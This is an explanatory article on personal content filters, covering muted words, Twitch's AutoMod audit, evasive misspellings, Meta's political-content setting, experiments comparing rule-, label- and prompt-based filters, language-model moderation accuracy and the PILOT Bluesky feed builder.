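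Hiding abuse can also be dangerous. A stand-up comedian in India who had received rape threats wanted threatening posts to stay visible because they might be a warning of violence offline. ADL's guide raises the same problem and recommends putting hidden posts in a separate folder, where the target or somebody they trust can check them. A user may need to know about threats but be unable to bear reading insults, and the two may contain the same words.

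Jhaver and colleagues chose people who seemed likely to benefit from such tools, and deliberately included more Black and LGBT users. Their interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. Disabled people interviewed for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) about hate they had received online made similar complaints. Participants who had used word filters said the filters hid harmless comments and let hateful ones through, and one complained about a ready-made filter on Twitch, a live-streaming site.

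### What Twitch's filter blocked

Twitch's main filter, AutoMod, uses machine learning rather than a word list to catch unwanted messages in the chat beside a live video. Each streamer can choose how strict it should be about different kinds of message. In principle, it could judge a whole sentence, which a word list can't do. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does.

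The team set up streams that nobody else could see and wrote three bots. One posted messages in the chat, another recorded those that appeared, and the third recorded those that AutoMod held back, along with the reason listed for each. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team had to open about 30 accounts to finish. They tested more than 107,000 messages from four collections in which researchers had already labelled messages as hateful or harmless. The table gives the results with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest.

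| Collection | What it contains | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written hate that is mostly implied | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real tweets with implied hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let 78% of the hateful messages through. On DynaHate, it blocked the same share of hateful and harmless messages, so a blocked message there was no more likely to be hateful than one it let through. In ordinary chat, it would probably block less than 16% of harmless messages, because few people write them to fool a detector. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, raising the strictness from the lowest active setting to the highest increased the share of hateful tweets blocked only from 5.3% to 6.4%.

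Shukla and colleagues then tested how much AutoMod's decisions depended on particular words. They took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod blocked all 110. The new versions were more offensive, so blocking them was correct, but the originals were hateful too. A language model classified 90% of the missed messages from three of the collections as free of swearing.

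For the opposite test, the team picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write educational or supportive messages around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a middling setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context. The messages were built around words likely to trigger the filter, so these percentages don't apply to harmless chat in general. AutoMod held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely" in the main audit, but it let through a message proposing a separate class for trans students so that they wouldn't disgust the writer.

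AutoMod also seems to have filtered each message independently of the rest of the conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent in a row, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones.

AutoMod thus made the same mistakes as a word list, although it isn't one. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) describes the same two errors in research models for detecting abuse, which miss abuse that lacks strong keywords and flag harmless posts that contain them. A program that learns from examples can come to rely on slurs if most of the abusive examples contain them.

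The shortcut isn't inevitable, though. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven freely available language models, some small enough to run on a laptop, and tested them on 10,000 messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24% of the same ones. But the models' scores imply that between a fifth and a third of the messages they flagged were harmless. Half of the test messages were hateful, and in a chat with much less hate, harmless messages would make up a larger share of those flagged.

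### New words and deliberate misspellings

Even a word list that works perfectly today will get worse, because language changes on its own and some writers change their wording in response to filters.

Slang, new insults and new names for groups belong to the first kind of change. A participant in Jhaver and colleagues' study said that ideas about discrimination keep evolving, so a scale for it would be obsolete as soon as a platform released it. A user with a word list can mostly keep up by adding new words, because the words are in public use and people aren't trying to hide them. After each addition, the filter works again until another new word appears.

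Writers who adapt are harder to deal with because they respond to what the user does. One of the interviewees said that he could "invent 20, 30 ways to say that word that you just blocked". That is probably an underestimate. Take a five-letter insult in which each letter has three possible forms, such as "i", "1" and "!". That gives 3⁵ = 243 spellings. If the writer can also put a full stop in any of the four gaps between letters, each spelling has 2⁴ = 16 versions, for a total of

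243 × 16 = 3,888

A human reader would recognise nearly all of them. Shukla and colleagues ran a similar test on AutoMod, altering 50 sensitive phrases with changes such as added spaces, punctuation or different spelling. AutoMod caught all 50 originals, but only 4% of the altered phrases for some kinds of change. It did better with a few notorious slurs, and for one of them it missed only the version spelled backwards.

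A platform can undo some of these tricks before it compares words, for instance by turning "1" back into "i" and deleting spaces and full stops. But this also creates false matches, such as finding "bigot" in "a big otter" once the spaces are gone.

Writers can also avoid a word without misspelling it, and then correcting the spelling won't recover the word. The linguistic anthropologist Kendra Calhoun studies how people on TikTok avoid words that they believe the platform will suppress. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates), an interview for the University of Illinois, Calhoun gives examples such as "unalive" for "kill", a picture of corn for "porn" (because they rhyme) and "accountant" for "sex worker". When writing about race, some people replace the word "white" with "blank google doc" or a picture of a tooth.

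Most of these writers are not trying to reach people who have muted the subject. Calhoun found that the people most afraid of having their posts suppressed came mainly from marginalised groups, and many were discussing their own lives. But their substitute words also get past personal filters. Someone who muted "suicide" after a death in the family may well see a sympathetic post about a friend who "unalived" himself, even though its writer was thinking only about TikTok's rules.

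The two causes can also overlap. "Unalive" is now easy to find on Twitter too. "Le dollar bean" began as TikTok's text-to-speech misreading of "le$bean", a disguised spelling of "lesbian", and lesbian users then adopted it as a name for themselves. By then it was ordinary slang that a user could add to a mute list like any other word.

A private mute list is harder to evade by trial and error than a platform's filter. Someone who posts on TikTok can see what happens to the post, change a word and try again. A stranger sending abuse on X doesn't normally know which words the target has muted, so they can't test their spelling against the list. But they can guess that it includes the common slurs, and a disguised spelling meant to get a slur past the platform's filter will probably get it past the target's list too.

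### What word lists do well

Participants in Jhaver and colleagues' study still found the word filter easier to understand than the sliders. Everyone could predict that a post with a muted word would disappear. With the toxicity slider, one man compared two insulting comments and couldn't see why the system rated one as worse than the other. Another participant asked whether the system rated single words, expressions or the sentiment of the whole tweet. When a word list wrongly hides a post, the user can usually find the word responsible and delete it. Streamers could not have made a similar fix for most of the messages that AutoMod missed in the Twitch audit, because no setting would have caught them.

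Word lists are also quick to run and easy to set up. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison, the keyword filter processed the whole collection in less than a minute, while the most accurate version of the detector needed more than three hours. A faster version of the detector took little more than a minute and was nearly as accurate, so speed alone wasn't a strong argument for keywords even in 2013. But a user can set up a short list in a few seconds, and nobody has to label thousands of posts first.

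Muted words work best when the user objects to the word itself. Some people never want to see a particular slur, no matter who writes it or why, so the Australian student's objection doesn't apply to them. Muting can also work well for a person's full name, if it is unusual, and for text that software adds automatically. For example, Mastodon's technical documentation describes a filter that removes posts copied from Twitter by looking for "from birdsite" and "@twitter.com". The copying software puts the same few words in every post, so the user doesn't have to anticipate synonyms or disguised spellings.

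Platforms could make longer lists easier to build. One participant wanted ready-made groups of words for categories such as sexism, and to see which words her friends had muted. This would help people who can't think of the words or don't want to type them, but they would be relying on somebody else's idea of what is sexist. Platforms could also flag matching messages instead of hiding them. A participant in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* liked how the dating app Tinder picks out a message with possibly inappropriate words and asks whether the user wants to block and report the sender. The list then only needs to find messages that might be abusive, because the user judges each one. But the user has to read the messages to judge them, which most people who mute a word are trying to avoid.

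## A topic switch: Meta's setting for political content

A topic filter saves users from having to think of words. They choose a subject, and the platform decides which posts belong to it. Since early 2024, Instagram and Threads (Meta's text-based network) have had this kind of setting for political posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

### From "Limit" to "standard"

The Dispatch's *Assessing Claims That Meta Is Restricting Political Content on Its Platforms* confirms that Instagram announced the policy on 9 February 2024. The two apps would no longer "proactively recommend" political posts in places such as Explore, Reels and suggested posts in the feed. Posts from followed accounts would appear as before, and users would get a control to turn political recommendations back on. Owners of professional accounts could check whether their recent political posts had made their accounts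 ineligible for recommendation. If so, they could edit or delete the posts, ask for a review, or stop posting about politics for a while.

WKYC lists the control's two options as "Limit" and "Don't limit". Engadget's *Meta limits 'political' content recommendations on Instagram and Threads* reported that Meta had switched the limit on by default. In late March, The Markup (2024) noted that Instagram was full of tutorials on opting out. Some people who opted out found their choice undone on 26 June, the day before the first debate of the US presidential election. According to Accountable Tech's *Meta's Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024), the app switched users back to "Limit" each time they reopened it. Meta called this an error.

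Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* reported that the setting would now have three levels (less, standard and more), with "standard" as the default. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated on 18 September 2025, confirms that it may recommend political posts from accounts people don't follow, and that users can still adjust the amount. A Meta guide updated on 2 March 2026 still listed the control, though the exact controls vary by region and device. People who want less politics now have to find the setting and change it, whereas in 2024 they could leave it alone.

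### What counts as political

Meta has described political content in several ways.

| Date | Where | What counts as political |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Announcement | Posts "potentially related to things like laws, elections, or social topics" |
| March 2024 | Inside the app | Posts likely to mention governments, elections or social issues that affect "a group of people and/or society at large" |
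| September 2025 | Policy page | The same wording as in the announcement |
| March 2026 | Guide to controls | Posts potentially related to governments, elections or "topics touching on certain social issues" |

A Meta spokesperson gave CNN another version, quoted by TribLive, that covered content "likely to be about" topics related to government or elections. Under this wording, it matters whether a post is about government or only mentions it. A post announcing that the council has reopened a swimming pool mentions a government, but most people would say it is about the pool. The 2026 wording sounds narrower because it covers only "certain" social issues, but the guide doesn't list them.

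Two hypothetical Instagram users, Anna and Ben, both want "less politics". Anna is sick of politicians. Ben enjoys political jokes but wants a break from subjects that people fight about in the comments. Here is how they would sort five posts from accounts neither follows.

| Post | How the definition could cover it | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood warning that tells people to move their cars and blames the mayor for broken pumps | It mentions local government | Keep | Keep |
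| A photo of two brides, captioned "Illegal when we met" | It refers to a law and a social topic | Keep | Hide |
| A study of how well a new vaccine works | Vaccination affects society at large | Keep | Hide |
| A review of a film about the war in Ukraine | Governments are fighting the war | Keep | Hide |
| A joke about a president falling asleep in a meeting | It mentions a head of government | Hide | Keep |

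Meta doesn't publish its decisions on individual posts, so the second column shows only how the wording could be interpreted. On a narrow reading, the filter might hide just the flood warning and the joke. Anna wanted the joke hidden but not the warning, so her precision is 50%. Ben loses two posts he wanted and still sees all three he didn't want, so his precision and recall are both zero. On a broad reading, the filter hides all five posts. Ben's precision rises to 60% and his recall to 100%, while Anna's precision falls to 20%.

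Widening the definition therefore helps Ben and hurts Anna, although they chose the same option. They would probably agree about a campaign advert and most other posts that are clearly about an election. But a definition that includes social topics covers many posts on which they could differ.

### Who draws the boundary

Anna and Ben know what they want, but they can choose only the label "political", and Meta decides what it covers. Anna can't tell Instagram that she means politicians but not vaccines. Their problem differs from that of Hart's lawmakers, who didn't know what they wanted, and that of the lawyers using STAIRS, who had to guess at vocabulary. Meta's newer controls may help because they let people name their own topics.

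What counts as political can also change while the setting stays the same. Suppose a cookery channel posts a video comparing gas and electric hobs on Monday, and on Tuesday the government proposes a ban on gas hobs. The video now concerns a possible law. If the filter treats it as political, Anna may stop seeing it, although neither she nor the channel has changed anything. She may not know the video is missing and, unlike somebody who mutes words, she has no list to edit.

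Meta can also change its definition of political content. It told CNN that the definition "will evolve" as it consulted users and outside experts. That is sensible because the subject keeps changing, but people who chose "Limit" in March 2024 were also agreeing to later versions of the definition.

Techdirt's *Meta’s Plans To Downplay Political Content Is, Itself, A Political Decision* considered which topics the definition might cover. Climate change, mental health, poverty, housing and traffic all seemed to fit, but it was unclear whether a discussion of hospital billing did. It concluded that "the politics here is in the deciding". A platform that hides posts about same-sex marriage as political but shows other wedding photos has, intentionally or not, taken a position on which marriages are controversial.

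### Why Meta limited politics and then stopped

Meta's main explanation for the limit was that people had said they wanted to see less political content (quoted in NPR, 2024). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave another reason in an interview quoted in *Progressive Instagram accounts saw 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content* (Clanton, 2024). He did not think it was Instagram's place to show people a "hot take" from an account they hadn't chosen to follow, and he thought the problems outweighed any gain in engagement or revenue.

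In January 2025, Mosseri explained the reversal by saying that many people had made it clear they wanted political posts and that it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around them (The Washington Times, 2025). The first reason is consistent with what Meta had said a year earlier, because some users can want more politics while others want less, and a default can suit only one of these groups.

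The second reason also applies to the new setting, because "less" still requires some way of telling which posts are political. A graded setting might reduce the problem. If a classifier estimated a 55% chance that the vaccine study was political, a two-way switch would have to show it or hide it, but a graded setting could move it down a little. It would still treat a post the same way for Anna and Ben when only one of them objects to it.

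Critics had objected to the default as much as to the definition. In April 2024, more than 200 creators signed an open letter from Accountable Tech, an American campaign group, asking Meta to make the limit opt-in instead of opt-out. This was a fair point about user control. Meta may have been right that most people wanted less politics, but leaving a default unchanged is weak evidence of what somebody wants, particularly if they don't know the setting exists.

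### What happened to reach

Accountable Tech also tried to measure the effect of the limit. It collected weekly figures from five Instagram accounts with almost 13.5 million followers combined, including those of Hillary Clinton and the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD. For each week from 8 March to 24 May 2024, it divided the number of people each account reached by the number of posts, stories and reels the account had published. It then fitted a trend line to each account's results. On average, the lines fell each week by 6.5% of the first week's level, or 65% over ten weeks.

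This is weak evidence that the limit caused the fall. Instagram shows account owners only the last three months of figures, so the data start about ten days before the limit reportedly took effect. A decline that began earlier for some other reason would look much the same. The study had no comparison group, such as cookery accounts, and a switch from reels to stories could also have changed the average. Clanton reported that only left-leaning accounts had volunteered and that Meta said other factors might explain the drop. Ky Polanco, who co-founded one of the five accounts, told Clanton that the account's average post reached about a million people but its posts on abortion reached about 300,000. That comparison avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't show how abortion posts did before the limit.

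*Instagram Shadowbans* (Shao, 2025), a master's thesis, used a neural network to predict how many likes each of 163,179 posts would get. The posts came from 312 accounts, including cookery accounts, cat accounts and politicians' accounts. If the predictions got worse without a similar change in the posts themselves, that suggested Instagram had changed how it distributed them. Shao concluded that the February 2024 policy probably reduced the reach of politicians' posts. Likes are only an indirect measure of reach, because people can see a post without liking it.

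Counting the political posts that users saw would be more direct, but the available counts lack a baseline. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that about 41% of the Explore feed was political between July and November 2024 for one automated Instagram account that followed American political figures and media. Democracy Reporting International ran five test users in the week before Germany's February 2025 election and found political content in 36.6% of the videos Instagram recommended. Neither figure shows what the setting did, which would require comparing matched accounts with the setting in different positions. Derksen's *Effects of Political Content Recommendations on Instagram* describes a field experiment that could measure this effect by randomly assigning users to switch political recommendations back on, but the abstract gives no results.

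There is much more data about Facebook, where Meta began reducing political posts in 2021. That policy worked differently, partly by giving less weight to comments and shares when ranking political posts, and it also affected accounts people followed. *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) covers 2.5 million posts by Italian politicians and fringe accounts. Average views for re-elected members of parliament fell 72%, from about 53,000 a post to 15,000, and recovered to only 65% of the original level after Meta reversed the policy. The fringe accounts lost fewer views per post and posted more often, so their total reach grew. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) reports that reactions to posts from 40 American news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to 21 other pages rose. These studies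 make it likely that Meta can sharply reduce how much people see of a subject, but they don't measure the Instagram setting.

### What a topic filter can catch

Anyone who read the post "Four more years of this? No thanks" during a campaign would know it was about an election. A sensible list of muted words wouldn't catch it, because every word in the post is common. A topic filter could catch it, and the user wouldn't have to update a list whenever a new candidate appeared.

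Blocking political accounts wouldn't have the same effect as Meta's setting. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) examined about 187 million posts from pages and groups followed by some 1,100 Americans. Pages devoted to politics produced only 16% of the political posts. Another 31% came from non-political pages, where about one post in seven was political. A user who blocked those non-political pages to avoid politics would also lose their other posts, about six in every seven.

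Zaman and colleagues used a language model to label each post, and it was 97% accurate on 500 posts that they had labelled themselves. Half of the test posts were political, however, and a real feed may contain far fewer. Giglietto cites a figure from Meta that political content made up about 3% of what people saw on Facebook. If a filter were right about 97% of political posts and 97% of all others, its precision on such a feed would be

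(0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.03) = 50%

Half of the posts it hid would not be political, even by the definition it was built to apply. If 18% of posts were political, as Zaman and colleagues estimated for the pages and groups people follow, about 88% of the posts it hid would be political.

Anna may not mind losing some harmless recommendations, since Instagram has plenty of others to show her, but she would mind missing the flood warning. The 2024 limit never applied to followed accounts, so she could have kept it from filtering out the warning by following whoever issues flood warnings in her town.

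## A YouTube experiment comparing rules, labelled examples and prompts

Wang and colleagues had people build YouTube filters in three ways: writing rules, labelling examples and writing prompts. They then measured how well each filter agreed with the person who made it.

### Fifteen minutes with each tool

The 37 participants had no programming experience and were mostly undergraduates at two American universities. Wang and colleagues asked them to imagine that they made YouTube videos and that their videos about gun control had gone viral. The team took real comments from three gun-control videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news show. They used an automatic toxicity score to select 800 comments, about half of them toxic, so that participants would have enough to remove.

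Each participant first marked 100 comments "keep" or "remove", keeping 65 on average. The team tested the filters against these labels. For half of the comments, at least a quarter of participants disagreed with the majority, so no single filter would have suited everyone. Participants then spent 15 minutes with each tool, in random order, working on a separate set of comments. The team recorded each filter every 30 seconds to see how its performance changed.

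Besides allowing paired lists and exceptions, the rule tool addressed some common weaknesses of muted words. A language model suggested similar phrases, and an optional setting caught repeated letters ("coooool"), lookalike characters, plurals and different tenses.

To label examples, participants only had to choose "keep" or "remove". With the prompt tool, they could add examples to their description or ask a language model to reword it. A version of GPT-4 released in November 2023 then judged the comments in batches of ten, applying each prompt separately.

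The prompt tool was a compromise between quality and speed. When the team sent all of a user's prompts to GPT-4 in one request, the model sometimes skipped comments or ignored a prompt. Taking a majority vote over several runs often took more than five minutes, so the final version ran each prompt once.

### More comments caught, and more mistakes

Wang and colleagues compared the filters on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, the F-score that Jeon and colleagues had used for spoilers:

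F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The filter that muted "strike" had a precision of 40% and a recall of 60%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.48. F1 is low if either figure is low. A filter that hid all 1,000 posts in that example would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 4%. Their ordinary average is 52%, but the filter's F1 would be 0.08.

The table shows the average differences after 15 minutes. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

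| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts did best because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Their recall was 0.232 higher, which means they caught about eight more of the 35 comments to be removed. But accuracy hardly changed, so they must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Both counts are rough estimates from averages.

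Participants disagreed about whether they would accept such a trade-off. One preferred a filter that was too broad to one that was too narrow, because there would always be more posts to read. Another worried about ending up in an echo chamber and wanted to keep seeing some comments that annoyed them.

Participants also worked quickly with prompts, reaching 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. Rules improved more slowly but kept catching more unwanted comments until the end of the session. Their recall was 0.277 below that of prompts at five minutes and 0.232 below at fifteen, so a longer session might have narrowed the gap further.

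### Why precision stalled

Precision stopped improving with all three tools. With rules, it fell during the first five minutes and then stayed level, and with prompts it changed little after the first few minutes. Wang and colleagues noticed that participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing existing ones, and that many found narrowing harder.

Adding a category can't restore a wrongly removed comment, because the filter removes any comment that matches at least one rule or prompt. Suppose a user wants 35 comments removed, and the filter removes 20 comments, 12 of them correctly. The user then adds a category that removes another ten, six of them correctly. Recall rises from 12 out of 35 to 18 out of 35, but precision stays at 60%. To raise precision, the user has to work out what was wrong with the first category.

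This explanation doesn't fit the labelling tool, where participants had no categories to add. Its precision started very low and rose quickly for five minutes, but still finished below that of the other two tools.

Some participants tried to make their prompts more precise but found it difficult. One wanted to separate mild insults, such as calling somebody a fool, from attacks that could do harm. Another wanted GPT-4 to tell threats apart from other comments that used the words "shoot" or "kill". When descriptions failed, several people wrote rules into their prompts, such as removing comments that called people "stupid, dumb, idiots". Others pasted in comments that the filter had got wrong, and four people used more than five examples. They resorted to the methods of the other two tools, which suggests that many of them could recognise a mistake but not describe what was wrong with it.

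### Attacks on organizations

One participant wanted to remove "personal attacks against an organization". They made one list of phrases for personal attacks and another for organizations, and the rule removed comments containing a phrase from each list. They found that this didn't express what they meant.

Suppose the first list contains "idiot", "corrupt" and "liar", and the second contains "police", "Congress" and "NRA" (the National Rifle Association, an American gun-rights group). The rule would then treat four invented comments as follows.

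| Comment | Rule's decision | Attack on an organization? |
|---|---|---|
| "The NRA are corrupt liars" | Remove | Yes |
| "You idiot, the NRA didn't write that bill" | Remove | No, it insults another commenter |
| "Police arrested some idiot for shooting at road signs" | Remove | No, it insults the gunman |
| "The gun lobby has blood on its hands" | Keep | Yes |

The last comment gets through because its words aren't on the lists, which is the problem the lawyers had with "air truck". The participant could fix this by adding "gun lobby" and "blood on its hands". But the two wrongful removals happen because the rule checks whether a comment contains an attack and mentions an organization, while the participant cared about whether the attack was aimed at the organization.

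Longer lists can't solve this. "The senator called the NRA corrupt" and "The NRA called the senator corrupt" contain the same words, so no rule made from single words can remove one and keep the other. A phrase such as "called the NRA" would separate them, but the user would need a similar phrase for every organization and every way of attacking it. An exception for "you idiot" would keep the second comment in the table, but it would also keep "You idiot, the NRA are corrupt liars".

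Another participant's rule had the same weakness. It removed comments that contained the name of a political party or its supporters along with "kill", "dead" or "violence". Under videos about gun control, the rule would remove a comment like "Democrats want to reduce gun violence" as well as threats.

Unlike the rule tool, a prompt lets the user state the relationship in one sentence, such as "Remove comments that attack an organization." The language model still has to work out who is attacking whom, and the user may have to decide whether "Only an idiot would join the NRA" attacks the group or its members.

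### Which method suited which preference

Participants who had a feeling about what they disliked but couldn't clearly describe it found labelling easiest. They also rated it as less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. One said they would trust a program more than themselves to find patterns in their choices. But one participant worried that if all the comments they removed happened to mention Texas, the program would start removing anything about Texas.

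Labelling frustrated people who already knew what they wanted. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any such comments to label. Another didn't see why they had to make dozens of small decisions when they could just state their preference.

Prompts suited clear, general preferences, such as removing hate speech. One participant said that to block 1,000 unwanted words, a rule would have to list them all, while a prompt might need only ten for the model to generalize. Participants also read fewer comments while building a prompt filter (53 on average, compared with 133 for labels and 127 for rules), which matters when the comments are upsetting.

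Rules suited a specific topic or event. One participant said that if something like a bombing had affected them personally and they wanted to hear nothing about it, they would write rules with a short list of relevant words. Muting "strike" gave poor results because that user wanted to hide a whole kind of news but keep posts about labour disputes and baseball. Somebody avoiding one bombing can mute the name of the town, and may not mind losing harmless posts about the place for a while. A prompt could be worse here if the model also removed news about similar attacks elsewhere.

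These matches come from interviews with 13 participants and from written comments. Wang and colleagues didn't assign people different kinds of preference and test which tool worked best for each. Participants had no clear favourite when they ranked the tools for real-life use, even though prompts had scored best. Some preferred rules because they could see what had gone into the filter.

### Scoring people against their own labels

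The experiment covered one topic in one language, and its participants, mostly students, worked for 15 minutes at a time, whereas real users might adjust a filter over months. The comments were also unusually hostile, which probably made the filters' precision higher than it would be in an ordinary comment section.

Another problem is that participants labelled the test comments before they built their filters. Wang and colleagues asked them to label consistently, but acknowledged that reading more comments might change their standards. Suppose someone marks 35 comments for removal and would later change ten labels, five in each direction. A filter that matches their new view perfectly would also remove 35 comments, but only 30 of those were originally marked for removal, so its precision and recall would both be 30 ÷ 35, or 86%.

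Changes in users' views probably don't explain why prompts did better, because all three tools were tested against the same labels. They might explain part of the plateau, since an edit that brought a filter closer to the user's new view could count as a mistake under the original labels. The experiment had no second round of labelling, so it can't show how much this mattered. The students had only just seen these comments, so they were probably less consistent than the STAIRS lawyers, who knew their case well.

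People do change their labels. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, tested a tool that helps users revise a prompt by going through its mistakes. One participant used it to switch comments from "catch" to "not catch" after realising they had been wrong to catch them.

### Does a better model remove the plateau?

Some of GPT-4's mistakes were clearly not caused by the prompt. It removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and in another case it kept a comment that the participant had pasted into the prompt as an example to remove. The cause of other mistakes was less clear. One participant pointed out that GPT-4 might call words "extreme" that they wouldn't, and no model can tell from that word alone what a particular user considers extreme.

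One way to separate these causes is to keep the model the same and improve the prompt. The 16 participants in *Promptimizer* used the same version of GPT-4 as in the gun-control experiment. After three rounds of revision, average recall rose from 0.507 to 0.599, but precision rose only from 0.711 to 0.717. The study also reports F1 scores of 0.710 and 0.756, which don't fit those figures, because F1 as defined above can't be higher than the average of precision and recall. This discrepancy calls for some caution in interpreting the results, but they look much like the earlier plateau.

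Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) did raise precision in *Agile Deliberation*, which used a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5, to sort images. Nine people without professional moderation experience worked on two categories, "healthy food" and "paid to play" (images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment). The system showed them borderline images, such as a salad in a creamy sauce, and used their answers to rewrite the category's description. The table gives the results for people who used this system.

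| Description given to Gemini | Paid to play: precision | Paid to play: recall | Healthy food: precision | Healthy food: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Longer one that Gemini wrote without the user's help | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One revised using the user's answers | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Gemini applied the short descriptions too broadly and did better when they included the user's answers. The same model sorted the images each time, so the missing information was at least part of the problem. Letting Gemini expand the description without the user's answers helped less, because the added details were guesses about which images the user would count as a match. Some of the gain in precision came with lower recall, and the exact figures are uncertain because only nine people took part.

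A short description is sometimes specific enough. "Healthy food" already gave a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.92 for the participants who refined it by hand, presumably because Gemini applied the term much as they did. Their revisions slightly lowered F1.

*APeB* (2026), which tests how well language models rank items for individual users, found that larger models put the right item first more often when given the same request. But they still did worse when the request was vague than when it was detailed. A better model can guess more accurately what someone wants, but it doesn't have the details they left out.

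A new model can also apply the same prompt more strictly or loosely than the old one. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets using the same definitions. GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8% of them as hate speech, and the newer GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6%. Upgrading the model without changing the prompt might therefore improve the filter for someone with a narrow idea of hate speech, but make it miss tweets that someone with a broader idea wants filtered.

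Technical choices that the user never sees can also change the result. Presenting tweets in groups of six instead of one at a time lowered the share that the models labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. The tool in the gun-control experiment presented comments in groups of ten, so the grouping may have caused some of its odd decisions.

### Errors that remain when the rule is clear

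Newer models still make mistakes that a user can't fairly blame on the instruction. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5, with different rules for different settings. The rules for a shopping site banned all insults, while those for the chat of a video-game contest allowed most of them. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 with the shopping rules and 0.51 with the gaming rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive-sounding words even when the rules permit them. The gaming rules also banned fewer things, which may explain part of the drop.

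Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that language models tended to mistake comments that address someone as "you" for toxic ones. Replies deeper in a conversation address people more often, so the model Haiku's toxicity ratings rose with depth, while people's ratings fell slightly. A user who asked a model with this fault to remove toxic comments could lose ordinary replies without having written anything wrong.

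The two kinds of fault can be hard to separate, as a test using real communities' written rules shows. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 comments from almost 2,000 Reddit communities, along with each community's rules, and asked which rule, if any, each comment had broken. The model was right 58% of the time, while always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. It scored 69% on rules about civility but only 43% on rules against low-effort comments.

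The overall score is low partly because the marking was strict. In one example, a commenter accused somebody of working for a property owner and called the owner a rude name. GPT-5.2 picked the rule about respecting others, but the moderators had used a rule against calling people paid shills, so the answer counted as wrong. A personal filter would have hidden the comment under either rule. "Low-effort" is also a vague standard, and a new human moderator might need examples too before applying it.

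Past decisions can supply those examples. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that read instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice or a score. They gave each model the written rules, then added the five already moderated comments most similar to the one being judged. One model generally improved, while the other often just became more or less willing to report a violation. Pasting comments into prompts, as some participants did, can help, but whether it does seems to depend on the model.

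A filter can fail even when neither the model nor the wording is at fault. *Promptimizer* also reports a study in which ten YouTube creators used its tool for three weeks. One creator's filter for comments irrelevant to the video hardly worked because the model saw only the comments, so the creator suggested giving it information about the video. Another creator wanted to catch personal attacks on herself, but her filter also caught two viewers insulting each other.

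## Keyword and topic controls inside a Bluesky feed: the PILOT studies

PILOT, the Bluesky feed builder by Goyal and colleagues, puts its controls beside real posts. Someone who sees an unwanted post can click on a highlighted word or the author's name, choose to hide similar posts or rank them lower, and refresh the feed to see what changed. Participants in the YouTube experiment instead built their filters in a separate tool, for comments on videos they imagined having made.

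### Filters, weights and the age of a post

Each PILOT feed draws on existing Bluesky feeds that the user picks as sources. If the user adds inclusion filters, a post has to match at least one of them to stay. A post that matches any exclusion filter goes. PILOT can then sort the remaining posts by priority:

Priority = −g × ln(2 + age in hours) + sum of matching weights

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g controls how quickly posts sink as they age. The later version of PILOT offers three values of g. The table shows how old a post with a given weight can get before a brand-new post with no weight overtakes it.

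| Setting | Weight +1 | Weight +2 | Weight +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh first (g = 2.8) | 51 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Balanced (g = 1.8) | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Timeless (g = 0.5) | 13 hours | 4.5 days | 34 days |

A weight of +3 can therefore keep a post near the top for an afternoon or for a month. Few people could guess how long from the number, and two participants in the earlier study said they didn't know how much to change a weight. One participant never moved a weight by more than 1 at a time, while others were willing to move it by 5 or more. Two tried values as extreme as 50 and 10,000 to see what would happen. PILOT shows the calculation on each post, which some participants found helpful.

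### Seven participants, then ten

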